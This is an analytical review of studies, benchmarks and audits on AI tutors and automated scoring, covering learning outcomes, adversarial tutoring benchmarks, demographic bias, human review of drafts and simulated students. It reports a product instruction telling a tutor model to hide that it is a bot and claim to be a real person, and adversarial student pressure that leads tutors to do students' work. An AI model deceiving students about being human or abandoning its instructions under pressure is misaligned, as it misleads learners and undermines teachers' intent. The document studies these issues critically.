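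During practice, some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat program similar to ChatGPT that was instructed to act as a tutor. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, with two safeguards. Its prompt included correct solutions and common student mistakes supplied by teachers, as well as an instruction to give hints without revealing the answer.

| | Practice score (0 to 1) | Exam score (0 to 1) |
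|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Change with GPT Base | +0.137 (+48%) | −0.054 (−17%) |
| Change with GPT Tutor | +0.361 (+127%) | −0.004 (−1%) |

The table's figures come from the study's working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, and the abstract of the published version gives the same main percentages. Based on the standard errors, the exam loss with GPT Base could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 30%, and the effect of GPT Tutor could be anywhere from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 7%. The safeguards therefore prevented most or all of the harm, but there is no sign that they made students learn more than they would have from a textbook.

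GPT Base students could have done worse because they learned false solutions or because they skipped the thinking. GPT Base often gave false solutions. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each problem, it was right only 51% of the time. But on problems where it often made logical errors, students lost many points in practice and hardly any extra points on the matching exam question, which suggests that skipping the thinking was the main cause. The experiment can't show which of GPT Tutor's two safeguards mattered more, because no class had only one of them.

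Asking students would not have revealed the problem. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam.

The exam came right after practice, so the study did not measure lasting effects. Researcher Alp Sungu says in Dolan (2026), *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, that his team tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering".

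### What later trials found

Two trials from 2026 had better results. The larger, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray, Sungu, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2026), covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. Instructors designed their own AI tools, such as practice tutors, coaches that ask questions, and role-play with simulated business partners. The researchers randomly assigned classes to use the tools immediately or wait a term.

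The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Most of the instructors made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before seeing an answer. That fits the Turkish result, but the tools varied too much to show which features helped.

The other trial challenges the Turkish result more directly because it used ordinary chatbots. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI right afterward, and 0.21 higher a week later.

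How students used the chatbot seemed to matter. Among AI users, 61% worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, and 9% had it do the work. Most of the rest did both. Students who had it do the work submitted better essays than students without AI, but the advantage was gone when they wrote unaided a week later. This comparison is weaker than the main result because students chose how to use AI, and less interested students may have chosen to delegate.

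The two experiments with unrestricted chatbots had opposite results, but they differ in too many ways to say confidently why. The Turkish students were younger, used an older model, and worked on problems that each had a single answer they could copy. According to Dolan, the vast majority of these students simply asked the chatbot for the answer.

Other recent evidence is less encouraging. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library scored substantially worse on an unaided test. FutureEd's *From the Field* presents a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as further evidence that students use AI to avoid thinking.

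### From a scenario to a score

Trials like these take months, so developers use benchmarks to compare models more quickly. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test cases with a fixed way of scoring them. *TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025), built at the company Scale AI, has 1,490 tutoring scenarios in six subjects, including calculus, biology and computer science. More than half contain images, such as a photo of handwritten work.

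Each scenario asks the model for one reply. The model has to clear up a student's confusion about an explanation, assess a student's solution, or give a hint to a student who is stuck. An expert in the subject writes an ideal reply and turns it into between 3 and 39 pass-or-fail criteria. Important criteria have a weight of 5 and minor ones a weight of 1. Serious faults, such as revealing the answer when the student needs a hint, have a weight of −5. A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decides which criteria describe the reply, and

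score = (sum of the weights of all criteria that describe the reply) ÷ (sum of the positive weights).

Suppose a student has dropped a minus sign and asks for a hint. A good reply identifies the missing sign (5 points), asks a question that leads to the next step (5), is friendly (1) and uses plain words (1). A reply that does all this but reveals the answer loses 5 points and scores 7 ÷ 12, or 58%, the same as a reply that withholds the answer but leaves out the guiding question. A school concerned about models giving away answers would need to know how often they do so, which the total score does not show.

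The judge is about as reliable as a human expert. It agreed with experts on 78% of the criteria in a sample, and the experts agreed with each other on 75%.

In the original *TutorBench* test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 55.7%, just ahead of GPT-5. Scale Labs' leaderboard now has Meta's Muse Spark first with 68.6%, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro with 56.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 has 53.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro has 53.0%, which is lower than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. The leaderboard doesn't include the leading models of late 2026.

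Scale Labs describes a score of 55.7% as failing "nearly half of the essential tutoring criteria". That is true only of these deliberately hard scenarios. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least three of five leading models scored below 50% on it, so the same models would probably do better with ordinary homework questions.

The format also disadvantages tutors that teach by asking questions. ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI designed to guide students instead of answering at once, scored 46.9%, compared with 55.3% for GPT-5 without it. Srinivasa and colleagues explain that study mode often gives part of an explanation and then waits for the student, while TutorBench scores a single reply. But study mode also made real mistakes. In one case, it called a student's wrong solution solid, while GPT-5 found the error.

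### Conversations that push a tutor to fail

Unlike the students in TutorBench, who want to learn, many real students want the answer. For *SafeTutors*, Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) wrote questions meant to provoke bad tutoring in mathematics, physics and chemistry. In their example of a failure, a student working on 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2. The unsafe tutor replies that x is 5 and shows every step, which is correct but leaves the student nothing to work out. A safe tutor would suggest putting 2 into the equation to check.

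The benchmark has 3,135 single questions and 2,820 conversations. In the conversations, the student starts with a legitimate problem and applies increasing pressure over five to eight turns. Three model judges vote on whether the tutor's behavior was harmful, and the *harm rate* is the share of cases judged harmful. The researchers tested ten open models and GPT-5 mini, all now old. The table shows GPT-5 mini's harm rates in mathematics for the benchmark's 11 categories.

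| Category | Example of the harm | Single question | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | The tutor does the thinking | 50% | 92% |
| Epistemic | The student accepts claims on authority | 36% | 31% |
| Metacognitive | The student stops checking their own work | 66% | 96% |
| Motivational | Shortcuts become tempting | 34% | 94% |
| Developmental and equity | The explanation is too hard or too easy | 20% | 80% |
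| Instructional | The tutor drifts from the lesson's goal | 21% | 80% |
| Behavioral | The tutor does the assignment | 50% | 90% |
| Integrity | It is unclear who did the work | 21% | 87% |
| Informational | The content is false or misleading | 12% | 6% |
| Reflective | The tutor never challenges an idea | 47% | 92% |
| Relationship | The student depends on the tutor | 14% | 88% |

GPT-5 mini rarely gave false information, but under pressure it nearly always did too much of the student's work. The ranking of two models can also reverse between single questions and conversations. In mathematics, GPT-5 mini's harm rate, averaged over the categories, was 34% for single questions and 76% for conversations. Llama 3.1 70B's rates were 63% and 57%, respectively, so it did much worse than GPT-5 mini on single questions but better in conversations.

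Hazra and colleagues conclude that longer dialogue makes tutors worse, with "pedagogical failures rising from 17.7% to 77.8%". Those figures are averages across models for the relationship category alone. Across all categories, the average rise was 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the subject. Students also push harder in the conversations than in the single questions, so pressure may explain the rise better than length does. Asking the same question at the start of a chat and again after several harmless turns would separate the effect of length from that of pressure.

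The study's results also don't fit its claim that every model exceeded a 60% harm rate in at least five categories with single questions. GPT-5 mini exceeded 60% in three categories in chemistry, two in physics and one in mathematics.

Every question was designed to cause a failure, so the harm rates do not estimate how often tutors fail in ordinary use. There is also no human benchmark for these rates. Having experienced teachers answer the same questions would show how much of a figure like 96% comes from a strict definition of harm.

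### Children in distress and unsafe requests

Neither TutorBench nor SafeTutors tests what a tutor does when a child may be in danger. Some of TutorBench's criteria cover emotions, but they concern students who are frustrated, confused or overwhelmed by the work. SafeTutors' categories cover 48 specific risks, including emotional attachment to the tutor but not self-harm, abuse or sexual content.

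*EduGuardBench* (2025) has models play teachers and tests their teaching and their safety against adversarial prompts (messages designed to make a model misbehave). *TutorCaseBench* (2026) uses cases from published research to test how 11 recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, support students with challenging behaviors.

The rubric method would work well for testing how a tutor responds to distress. A tester could place a message such as "nobody would notice if I didn't come back" in the middle of a fractions lesson. Experts in child protection would write the criteria, which would add points for taking the message seriously and naming an adult or a helpline to contact, and deduct points for promising secrecy or returning to fractions. The test would also need harmless messages such as "this homework is killing me", because a tutor that treats every complaint as an emergency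 would soon lose students' trust.

To test replies to unsafe requests, the tester could ask the same question, for example about extreme dieting, once as a 12-year-old and once as an adult. A difference between the replies, which is a warning sign in most matched-input audits, may be desirable here because age is a good reason to answer differently.

These tests need to use the whole product, because a foundation model can only reply, while a product can also block a message or alert a teacher. Alerts, however, require the vendor to monitor what children write. Human review offers more protection, but few schools could afford a person to check every message. In a British trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors checked an AI tutor's messages before students saw them and approved the vast majority unchanged.

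### When to help and when to hold back

A tutor that never gives away an answer may let down a student who has been stuck for ten minutes and is about to give up. SafeTutors counts giving a full solution as a harm, but it also counts frustration and emotional disengagement, so refusing to give the answer can avoid one harm and cause another.

Zhang, Ross and colleagues point out in *When Help is Unhelpful* that many benchmarks reward only one kind of behavior. *MathTutorBench* (2025), for example, favors guidance over answers in every situation. For their test, TutorMoments, experienced mathematics teachers picked moments from real tutoring sessions and judged whether the student needed more help or a greater challenge. A model then took over from the human tutor for three turns, with a simulated student replying.

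The researchers used 260 moments of each kind and two sets of instructions. The plain set told the model to use everything it knew about great tutoring. The detailed set explained when to help, when to challenge and what too much help looks like. A reply succeeded if it took the right approach without helping too much.

| Tutor | Help, plain | Challenge, plain | Help, detailed | Challenge, detailed |
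|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 21% | 86% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 22% | 90% | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 9% | 71% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27% | 5% | 77% | 53% |

With plain instructions, every model rarely challenged students who were ready for it. The human tutors did no better, scoring 46% for help and 18% for challenge, but the teachers had been asked to look for moments where tutoring went wrong, so the comparison is biased in the models' favor.

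The detailed instructions helped a great deal, which suggests a vendor's instructions can matter as much as its choice of model. But they also described what would score well on the test. A model could do well on both kinds of moment by always offering some help and some challenge. Claude Opus 4.8 may have done this, because its mix of teaching moves differed between the two kinds of moment by about the same amount with either set of instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's mix differed more than twice as much with the detailed instructions than with the other set, which is better evidence that it was adapting to the student.

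The right choice is often unclear even to teachers. When several of them judged whether a moment called for a challenge, they all agreed only 63% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, which also scored the replies, recognized challenges less accurately than help.

Three turns are too few to show what happens when a student stays stuck. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) says that, to its authors' knowledge, no earlier study had examined whether a tutor with safeguards changes its help as the difficulty continues. One reasonable compromise is for the tutor to solve a similar problem in full. The student gets real help but still has to solve the original problem, and the next attempt shows whether the help worked.

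### Fair tutors that teach badly, and the reverse

A tutor that gives away the answer in 40% of its replies to every group would pass a bias audit. A biased tutor can also do well on a benchmark, because averages hide the results of small groups, as they do in grading. If a tutor gives away the answer in 2% of its replies to native speakers and 12% of its replies to English language learners, who are a tenth of the students, its average is only 3%.

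Neither TutorBench nor SafeTutors breaks down its results by student group. One of SafeTutors' categories includes cultural and linguistic bias, but the judges rate each case separately rather than comparing replies to different students. A tester could measure both faults and bias by running every scenario with two different demographic cues, then reporting how often each fault occurs for each group and the gap between the groups.

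The Turkish experiment shows that a narrow gap between students' scores can be misleading. Both versions of GPT-4 reduced the spread of scores during practice, but the spread on the exam did not change significantly. A school that looked only at practice grades would have seen that GPT Base raised scores and reduced the differences between students, but not that it lowered their exam results.

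## Evidence from products and classrooms in use

Most bias audits test a foundation model with instructions that researchers wrote. A vendor's instructions and data, or a teacher's corrections, can remove a bias of the model's own or add a new one.

### What a vendor's instructions can change

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes a 2025 trial in schools by Google and the British mathematics platform Eedi, and includes the full instructions for one product. The product uses LearnLM, a version of Gemini that Google trained further for teaching. When a student picks a wrong answer, Eedi's software sends LearnLM the question, the student's answer, an explanation of the likely misconception and some sample replies. LearnLM's instructions are to ask one question at a time and not to give the correct answer. A general chatbot would have to work out the misconception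 by itself, so it would probably make more mistakes.

The same text contains the student's first name and predicted quiz score. The name is an implicit cue to gender and often ethnicity. The score matters more because the software uses it to choose instructions for LearnLM. If the score is at least 80%, LearnLM should help with "more advanced concepts". If it is below 50%, LearnLM should use "brief, simple language". Two students who make the same mistake can therefore get different tutoring by design. This may suit them both if the predictions are accurate. But if the predictions are too low for one group, its students get simpler tutoring even from an unbiased model, and an audit of LearnLM alone would not reveal the problem.

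The instructions also raise a question of honesty, because they tell LearnLM to hide that it is a bot and include a sample reply reminding rude students that "you are speaking to a real person". In the trial, a human tutor approved every message, and the researchers had told students that tutors might use AI, but the reminder would be a lie if no human tutor were involved.

A model may also fail to follow its instructions. In Li and colleagues' trial across 19 universities, one instructor rewrote a tool's prompt several times, but the tool kept answering the discussion questions.

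### One math tutor with different models inside

*Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models* (Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) audits LiveHint AI, a tutor that guides students step by step through problems from Carnegie Learning's math courses. Carnegie Learning's director of AI engineering describes the audit in Digital Promise's *How We Respond to the Unique Challenges of AI in EdTech Development* (2025).

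Carnegie Learning and researchers at Cornell, Columbia and the University of Michigan sent messages from simulated students to LiveHint. They started with a baseline message and changed one feature of it. Some versions added an explicit cue, such as "I am Spanish", while others changed American English to Indian English or added typos and slang. The researchers then compared how LiveHint behaved when it used different foundation models.

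The models responded differently to these changes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, was more likely to switch languages, such as to Spanish when a student mentioned Spain. It was also more likely to add explanations and use simpler language when a message contained typos or slang. Carnegie Learning named no other model in its account and gave no figures.

Neither behavior is clearly good or bad. A student from Spain might welcome an explanation in Spanish, or might need the English terms for the next test. Extra explanation could help a struggling student, but typos are poor evidence that someone finds the mathematics hard. Carnegie Learning suggests letting students choose their language instead of having the tutor guess. This would avoid the language problem, but it wouldn't address the simpler explanations, which a student may not notice.

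The audit also shows why a vendor can't test a product once and rely on the result. LiveHint can use a different model for each part of the system, and replacing any model could change how LiveHint treats students. Its filters need testing too. Carnegie Learning found that the models' own safeguards were not enough for students, so it added a detector that stops a conversation when a student uses harmful language. An auditor should check whether the detector stops harmless conversations more often when students write in slang or dialect.

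Like EduFair-Bench, the audit used simulated students, so it measured the tutor's behavior and not whether any real group learned less.

### Behavior plans for Annie, Lakeesha and Kareem

In August 2025, Common Sense Media published a test of AI assistants for teachers. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* describes the part on behavior intervention plans, which set out how a school will respond to a student's disruptive behavior. The testers generated plans with a MagicSchool tool and a Gemini shortcut in Google Classroom.

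The test was a matched-input audit. Its prompt described a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. The testers ran it 50 times with names that suggest a white student and 50 times with names that suggest a Black student. Each set of names was half male and half female.

For Annie, Gemini recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression and consistent praise or rewards. For Lakeesha, it recommended "immediate" responses. For Kareem, it advised the teacher to set clear expectations and teach better behavior, but did not mention rewards or how to respond to aggression. Common Sense Media concluded that plans for students with Black-coded names were more punitive and less supportive.

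Individual plans did not look biased. In *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025), Robbie Torney, who directs Common Sense Media's AI programs, said he read plans for the Black-coded names and thought they were "pretty good". He noticed the differences only when he compared all the plans for one set of names with all the plans for the other.

Google and MagicSchool both said they could not replicate the findings, but Google turned off the shortcut while it did more testing. MagicSchool said it already tells teachers not to enter students' names. Teachers may forget, so software that removes names automatically would be a better safeguard.

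The failure to replicate is weak evidence against the finding, because a test of this size can easily miss a real difference. Suppose that 60% of plans for white-coded names and 40% of plans for Black-coded names recommend rewards. If a company generated 50 plans of each kind, it would find a significant difference only about half the time. The companies did not give the number of plans they generated or the names they used in their published replies.

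The published evidence for the bias is also thin, because it consists of examples and a general description. Three plans could differ this much by chance. Common Sense Media could settle much of the dispute by publishing all the plans and having people who can't see the names count each kind of advice.

Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises against using AI to write behavior plans at all, because these plans require information from several sources over a long time, and the assistants have very little of it. This gives schools a reason to be careful with students of every race, even if the bias turns out to be small.

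### Human tutors check a model's messages

A seven-week trial in 2025 tested LearnLM on Eedi with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. When they got a question wrong, 91 of the students received a pre-written hint and the other 74 chatted with a tutor. The software randomly decided whether a person wrote the tutor's messages or LearnLM drafted them for a person to approve each one.

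LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, approved 74.4% of them unchanged. The figure rises to 76.4% if it includes drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji.

Tutors changed the other drafts mainly for reasons that had little to do with mathematical accuracy. About 44% of edits adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the student had understood. One tutor said students "just got frustrated" and lost interest. About 34% of edits made a message clearer or better suited to the context, and 20% changed its tone.

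After the trial, the tutors found no harmful content and five factual errors, which the researchers report as 0.1% of all drafts. In one, LearnLM added a word in Chinese characters to a question about triangles. In another, it misread a student's answer of "impossible" as "certain".

The 0.1% error rate is a minimum, because the tutors looked for errors only among the 926 drafts they had changed during the trial. An error in one of the 2,691 approved messages would have reached a student without being counted. The trial therefore can't show what share of LearnLM's errors the tutors caught. Checking a random sample of approved messages would help estimate how many they missed. If reviewers read 300 and found no errors, the true error rate among approved messages could still be as high as about 1%, or 27 messages.

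| Students who... | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Chats with a tutor worked much better than hints for correcting mistakes, whether the tutor or LearnLM drafted the messages. LearnLM's lead of 5.5 percentage points on the next unit is less certain, since the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4. All of LearnLM's results include the tutors' corrections, so they are not evidence that it would do as well alone. Google and Eedi ran the trial with their own model and platform.

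The trial did not break down its results by student group, and it was too small for such a breakdown to be useful. Only 2% to 11% of students at the five schools spoke English as an additional language. At those rates, about two to eight of the 74 tutored students would have spoken it as an additional language.

### Confusion and frustration in a programming tutor's logs

Logs of ordinary use record what happens when nobody checks each message. *Ensembling Large Language Models to Characterize Affective Dynamics in Student–AI Tutor Dialogues* (Zhang, Alghowinem and Breazeal, 2025) analyzes two semesters of logs from PyTutor, a tutor based on GPT-4o that gives programming students hints but withholds complete solutions. The logs cover 261 undergraduates at MIT, Georgia State University and Quinsigamond Community College.

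Three language models labeled the emotion in each message. They found confusion in 22% of student messages, curiosity in 16%, frustration in 9% and anxiety in 0.4%. The study reports 16,986 student messages, but its counts for each emotion imply about 8,540. The larger number probably includes the tutor's replies.

No person checked the labels, so nobody knows how well they match what students felt. A student who asks "Why doesn't this loop stop?" could be confused, curious or annoyed. Even accurate labels would be little evidence of learning, since in an experiment in Turkey by Bastani and colleagues, students who learned less with a chatbot did not notice that they had.

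The study describes negative feelings as often short-lived, because students left the "negative" state after 51% of negative messages. But the study defined that state as roughly the lowest third of all messages, and most messages were close to neutral. If moods changed at random from one message to the next, students would leave the lowest third about two-thirds of the time, so low moods lasted longer than chance would predict.

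The percentages also mostly describe heavy users. Students had a mean of about 65 conversation turns, counting PyTutor's replies, but a median of 16, and at least half had a single session. A student who gave up in frustration after three messages hardly affects the percentages.

The study reports no results by group or by college. Comparing the colleges would be a useful start, because an elite university and a community college are likely to have quite different students. Researchers could also check whether some groups are more likely to stop using PyTutor after a frustrating session.

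### Do disadvantaged students gain as much?

In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) report a trial of Medly in English schools. Medly is an AI tutor that sets science questions and marks students' written answers. For four weeks, half the students revised with Medly for about 30 minutes a week, and the others revised the same topic with other materials. The Medly group scored 2.56 marks higher on a 35-mark test, an effect of 0.33 standard deviations.

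The researchers compared students who qualify for free school meals, a common sign of low family income in England, with all other students. The effect was 0.28 standard deviations for students who qualify and 0.35 for the others. The difference between the groups was 0.57 marks, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.25 to +3.39.

Harrison and colleagues rightly conclude that there is no clear evidence of a difference. But the interval includes differences larger than Medly's average benefit, so the trial doesn't show that both groups gained equally. A trial of this kind would need about 6,400 students to have 80% power to detect a difference half as large as the average benefit, and this one ended with 644. Another 285 students, 31% of those who started, did not take the final test, and more of them came from the comparison group.

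The trial by Li and colleagues was perhaps large enough for such a comparison, but its main results are averages across all students. About half of the 25 instructors interviewed said that use of the tools was uneven or depended on context. One said that some students used theirs a lot and the rest only once. An average gain can therefore come mostly from the students who chose to use a tool.

The way students use a tool may also explain why some groups benefit more. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) describes a randomized experiment with 318 university students. Their gains from AI help were associated with how they used it. Some students did little with the AI's output, while others tried problems first, checked its answers and corrected its errors. The researchers did not assign these habits at random, so the link may partly reflect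 what students already knew.

Group results are harder to interpret when students drop out. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, reports a gain of 0.26 standard deviations for secondary students in Sierra Leone whose teachers used Gemini in half their mathematics lessons. The trial enrolled 1,763 students, but Contractor and Reyes list 1,423 in the analysis. If poorer students miss more school, for example, more of them may be missing from the results.

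### Scoring errors in Massachusetts and Texas

In 2025, a technical fault in automated scoring gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays on the Massachusetts state tests, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). A teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some scores did not match the essays. The district's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, reread three of them and found that two scores were off by one or two points. The third essay had received zero out of seven, and she gave it a six.

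Massachusetts already had people rescore 10% of essays in grades 3 to 8 and all essays in grade 10, according to DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. If the state picks the 10% at random, people should have rescored at least 140 or so of the faulty essays. Yet the state said it learned of the problem when it sent preliminary results to districts for checking.

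A fault this rare is very hard to detect in overall statistics. The wrong scores made up 0.19% of the total. Even if each affected essay lost three points, the state average would fall by less than 0.01 points, and agreement between the engine and human graders would hardly change. A better check would be to flag every large disagreement between an engine and a human grader and investigate what the flagged essays have in common.

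In Texas, by contrast, score corrections depend on who requests them. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports that requests to rescore written answers on reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 64,489 in spring 2026. After people rescored the answers, the state raised more than 13,300 scores, about one for every five requests.

The raised scores are not good evidence that the engine scores worse than people do. People had assigned 42% of the scores that the state later raised, even though the engine scores most essays. That comparison isn't quite fair to human graders either, because they get the answers that are hard for the engine to score. Schools also choose which tests to send back, and some scores that look too low are low by chance. A second grader will often raise those, however good the first grader was.

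According to The Austin Chronicle, rescoring raised the ratings of 38 schools in Arlington, and Texas can take over districts with low ratings. A student who was scored wrongly keeps that score unless the district requests rescoring. If richer districts request it more often, the correction process will favor their students. Neither state breaks down its published figures on these corrections by student group.

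Texas officials say their engine is not generative AI like ChatGPT, and Massachusetts describes a system trained on thousands of human-scored essays. Both cases are therefore better evidence about supervising automated scoring than about language models. But a school that grades with a language model needs the same supervision and is less likely to have a second scorer.

### What a human reviewer can catch

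Human review works best for a fault that is obvious in a single piece of work. The Lowell teacher could see that a good essay did not deserve a zero, and Eedi's tutors could see that a student was tired of LearnLM's questions. No study here measured what share of faults reviewers catch. A high approval rate can mean that the drafts were good or that reviewers read them carelessly. Prothero describes *automation bias*, people's tendency to trust automated suggestions too much, and Common Sense Media doubts that new teachers have the experience to judge AI-written material.

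To measure directly what share of errors reviewers correct, vendors could plant known errors in drafts and count how many the reviewers fix. The software would have to block any planted error that a reviewer approved, so that no student saw it. About 100 planted errors would be enough to estimate the share to within ten percentage points. Some should be subtle, such as a wrong step that leads to the right answer, because using only obvious mistakes would make the reviewers look better than they are.

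Bias is much harder for a reviewer to catch because each biased reply may be acceptable by itself. A teacher who reads Lakeesha's plan does not see the plan the same child would have received under the name Annie. She can only compare it with plans for other children, whose behavior also differs.

Even a teacher who kept careful records would have too few plans to detect bias reliably. Suppose again that a product recommends rewards in 60% of plans for white students and 40% of plans for Black students, and that a teacher writes five plans a year for each group. In more than a third of years, she would see no difference or a difference in the opposite direction. She would need about 95 plans for each group, or 19 years of plans, to have 80% power to detect the bias.

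A district that pooled its teachers' plans could collect that many in a few months. It could store data on students' groups separately, so that auditors can link it to the plans but the model can't use it. The pooled comparison would still mix bias with real differences in behavior, so the district would also need a matched-input audit of the product to separate them.

Reading a large batch of essays can also reveal faults unrelated to differences between groups. The newsletter of ClassCloud, a software vendor, reports that Crocker-Roberge later read nearly 1,000 essays from Lowell and found that the engine took off points without good reason, for example when students quoted a passage without quotation marks. A rubric that covers punctuation might justify a small deduction for missing quotation marks. A teacher who saw only one of these essays would probably have taken the lower score for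 an ordinary difference of opinion.

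## Limits of the current tests

Researchers who study automated scoring mention fairness far more often than they measure it. *Evaluating the Landscape of Automated Scoring with GenAI* (Li, Kurimchak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 107 studies published since January 2023. In its preliminary results, 55% of the studies mentioned fairness, but only 12 (11.2%) measured it.

Research on second-language learners has a similar gap. *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment* (Alghamdi and Alghizzi, 2026) reviewed 52 studies in which language models scored or commented on work in a second language. Nine compared groups of learners. Six compared proficiency levels, four compared first languages, and only two compared demographic categories.

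### What 34 people per group can show

The groups in those comparisons had a median of 34 people. By the usual power formula, a study with two groups of 34 has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is at least about 0.7 standard deviations, seven times the 0.10 limit at which testing programs flag a group. The chance falls to about 50% for a gap of 0.5 and to 7% for a gap of 0.10, hardly more than the 5% risk of a false alarm with a fair model.

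If researchers compare the model's errors instead of its scores, and errors vary a little over half as much as scores, the smallest gap the study can reliably detect falls to just under 0.4.

A finding of "no significant difference" between groups this small is very weak evidence of fairness. Even if the two groups' average scores were identical, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.48 to +0.48 standard deviations. Of the four studies in the review that looked for biased scoring, two found no significant difference. The other two found that models scored less proficient learners more harshly, which is the opposite of what score compression would produce.

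Alghamdi and Alghizzi cite one study that reported statistical power below 0.40 for several of its nonsignificant comparisons. That figure may be less informative than it looks, because any nonsignificant result gives a value below about 0.50 when researchers calculate power from the observed gap. They should calculate it for the smallest gap that would matter to students, preferably before collecting data.

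### How simulated students differ from real ones

Simulated students are available in any number, so they avoid the problem of small samples. Zhao and colleagues also defend their use in EduFair-Bench on ethical grounds, because an audit designed to reveal biased tutoring would expose real students to it. But the results are useful only if the simulated students behave enough like real ones.

In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos and colleagues tested this with real chats between British middle school students and human math tutors on Eedi. They gave a model each conversation up to a certain point, had it write the student's next message, and compared that with what the student had written. The table shows three of their methods: a simple prompt, a prompt with a summary of how the real student behaved in that same conversation, and a small model trained on real students'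 messages.

| Match with the real student's message | GPT-4.1, simple prompt | GPT-4.1, with the summary | Llama 3.1 8B, trained on real chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of message, such as an answer or a question | 50% | 51% | 68% |
| Right when the student was right, wrong when the student was wrong | 59% | 68% | 58% |
| Same error, when the student made one | 2% | 19% | 5% |
| Similarity in meaning (maximum 1) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

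The trained model also did best on the other three measures, which covered overlap in wording, estimated changes in knowledge, and how well the message fit the tutor's actual next reply. Three people who had taught or tutored math rated 190 student turns, and their ratings mostly ranked the methods in the same order.

No method could score 100%, because the same student might answer differently on another day. An audit needs messages that are typical of students rather than a prediction of one student's next message, but the imitations were poor by this measure too. Real students wrote 4.1 words per message on average, while GPT-4.1 wrote 10.9 even when given an example conversation. Prompted models also gave too many correct answers and asked too many questions. The trained Llama model's messages were too short, averaging 2.3 words. All the methods produced much the same style for every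 student, although some real students were terse and others talkative.

Teachers who tutored simulated students noticed similar faults. In interviews reported in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), they said the students' language was uniformly complex and their emotional reactions were lacking.

EduFair-Bench compares two conversations with the same simulated student, so a consistent gap is still evidence that the tutor responds to the label, but the gap may be a different size with real students. In the counseling test by Adamczyk and colleagues, models relied on labels more when they had little other information about a student. A tutor may therefore rely on a label more with a real student who types "ok" than with a simulated one who writes full sentences, in which case the benchmark would underestimate the bias.

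Adak and colleagues point out that a simulated student can be good enough for one purpose but not for another. Realistic mistakes are especially important for EduFair-Bench, because two of its five measures count only the tutor's replies to mistakes. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that designers should specify what a simulated student can and can't know, and how teaching should change its behavior.

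Training on individual students' records seems to work better than prompting. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a separate simulator for each of 60 people who played chess, wrote in English as a second language or practiced math. The chess simulators chose the same move as the real player 51% of the time, compared with 23% for a prompted GPT-5.4. After advice from a tutor, they switched to the recommended move 91% of the time, compared with 72%. The second result doesn't measure realism, because real players often misunderstand or ignore advice, and a simulator that always followed it would score 100%.

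Each chess simulator also needed 1,000 training records from its player. An auditor who wanted to simulate English language learners, for example, would need records from many such students, with demographic data. The Eedi chats have no demographic data, so nobody can use them to check whether models imitate some groups worse than others.

### Model judges have biases too

Model judges make large audits affordable, but they can favor answers for irrelevant reasons. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) lists preferences for answers in certain positions or of certain lengths, and for answers written by the judge itself or by related models. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) cites a study of 2,245 profiles in 24 occupations, in which language models favored job applications written by their own model family regardless of quality. The measured bias ranged from 67% to 82%.

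A model's favoritism toward its own replies can distort a ranking of tutors. In the TutorMoments test, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored replies that included its own. This favoritism is less of a problem when an audit compares groups of students, because the same tutor replies to every group.

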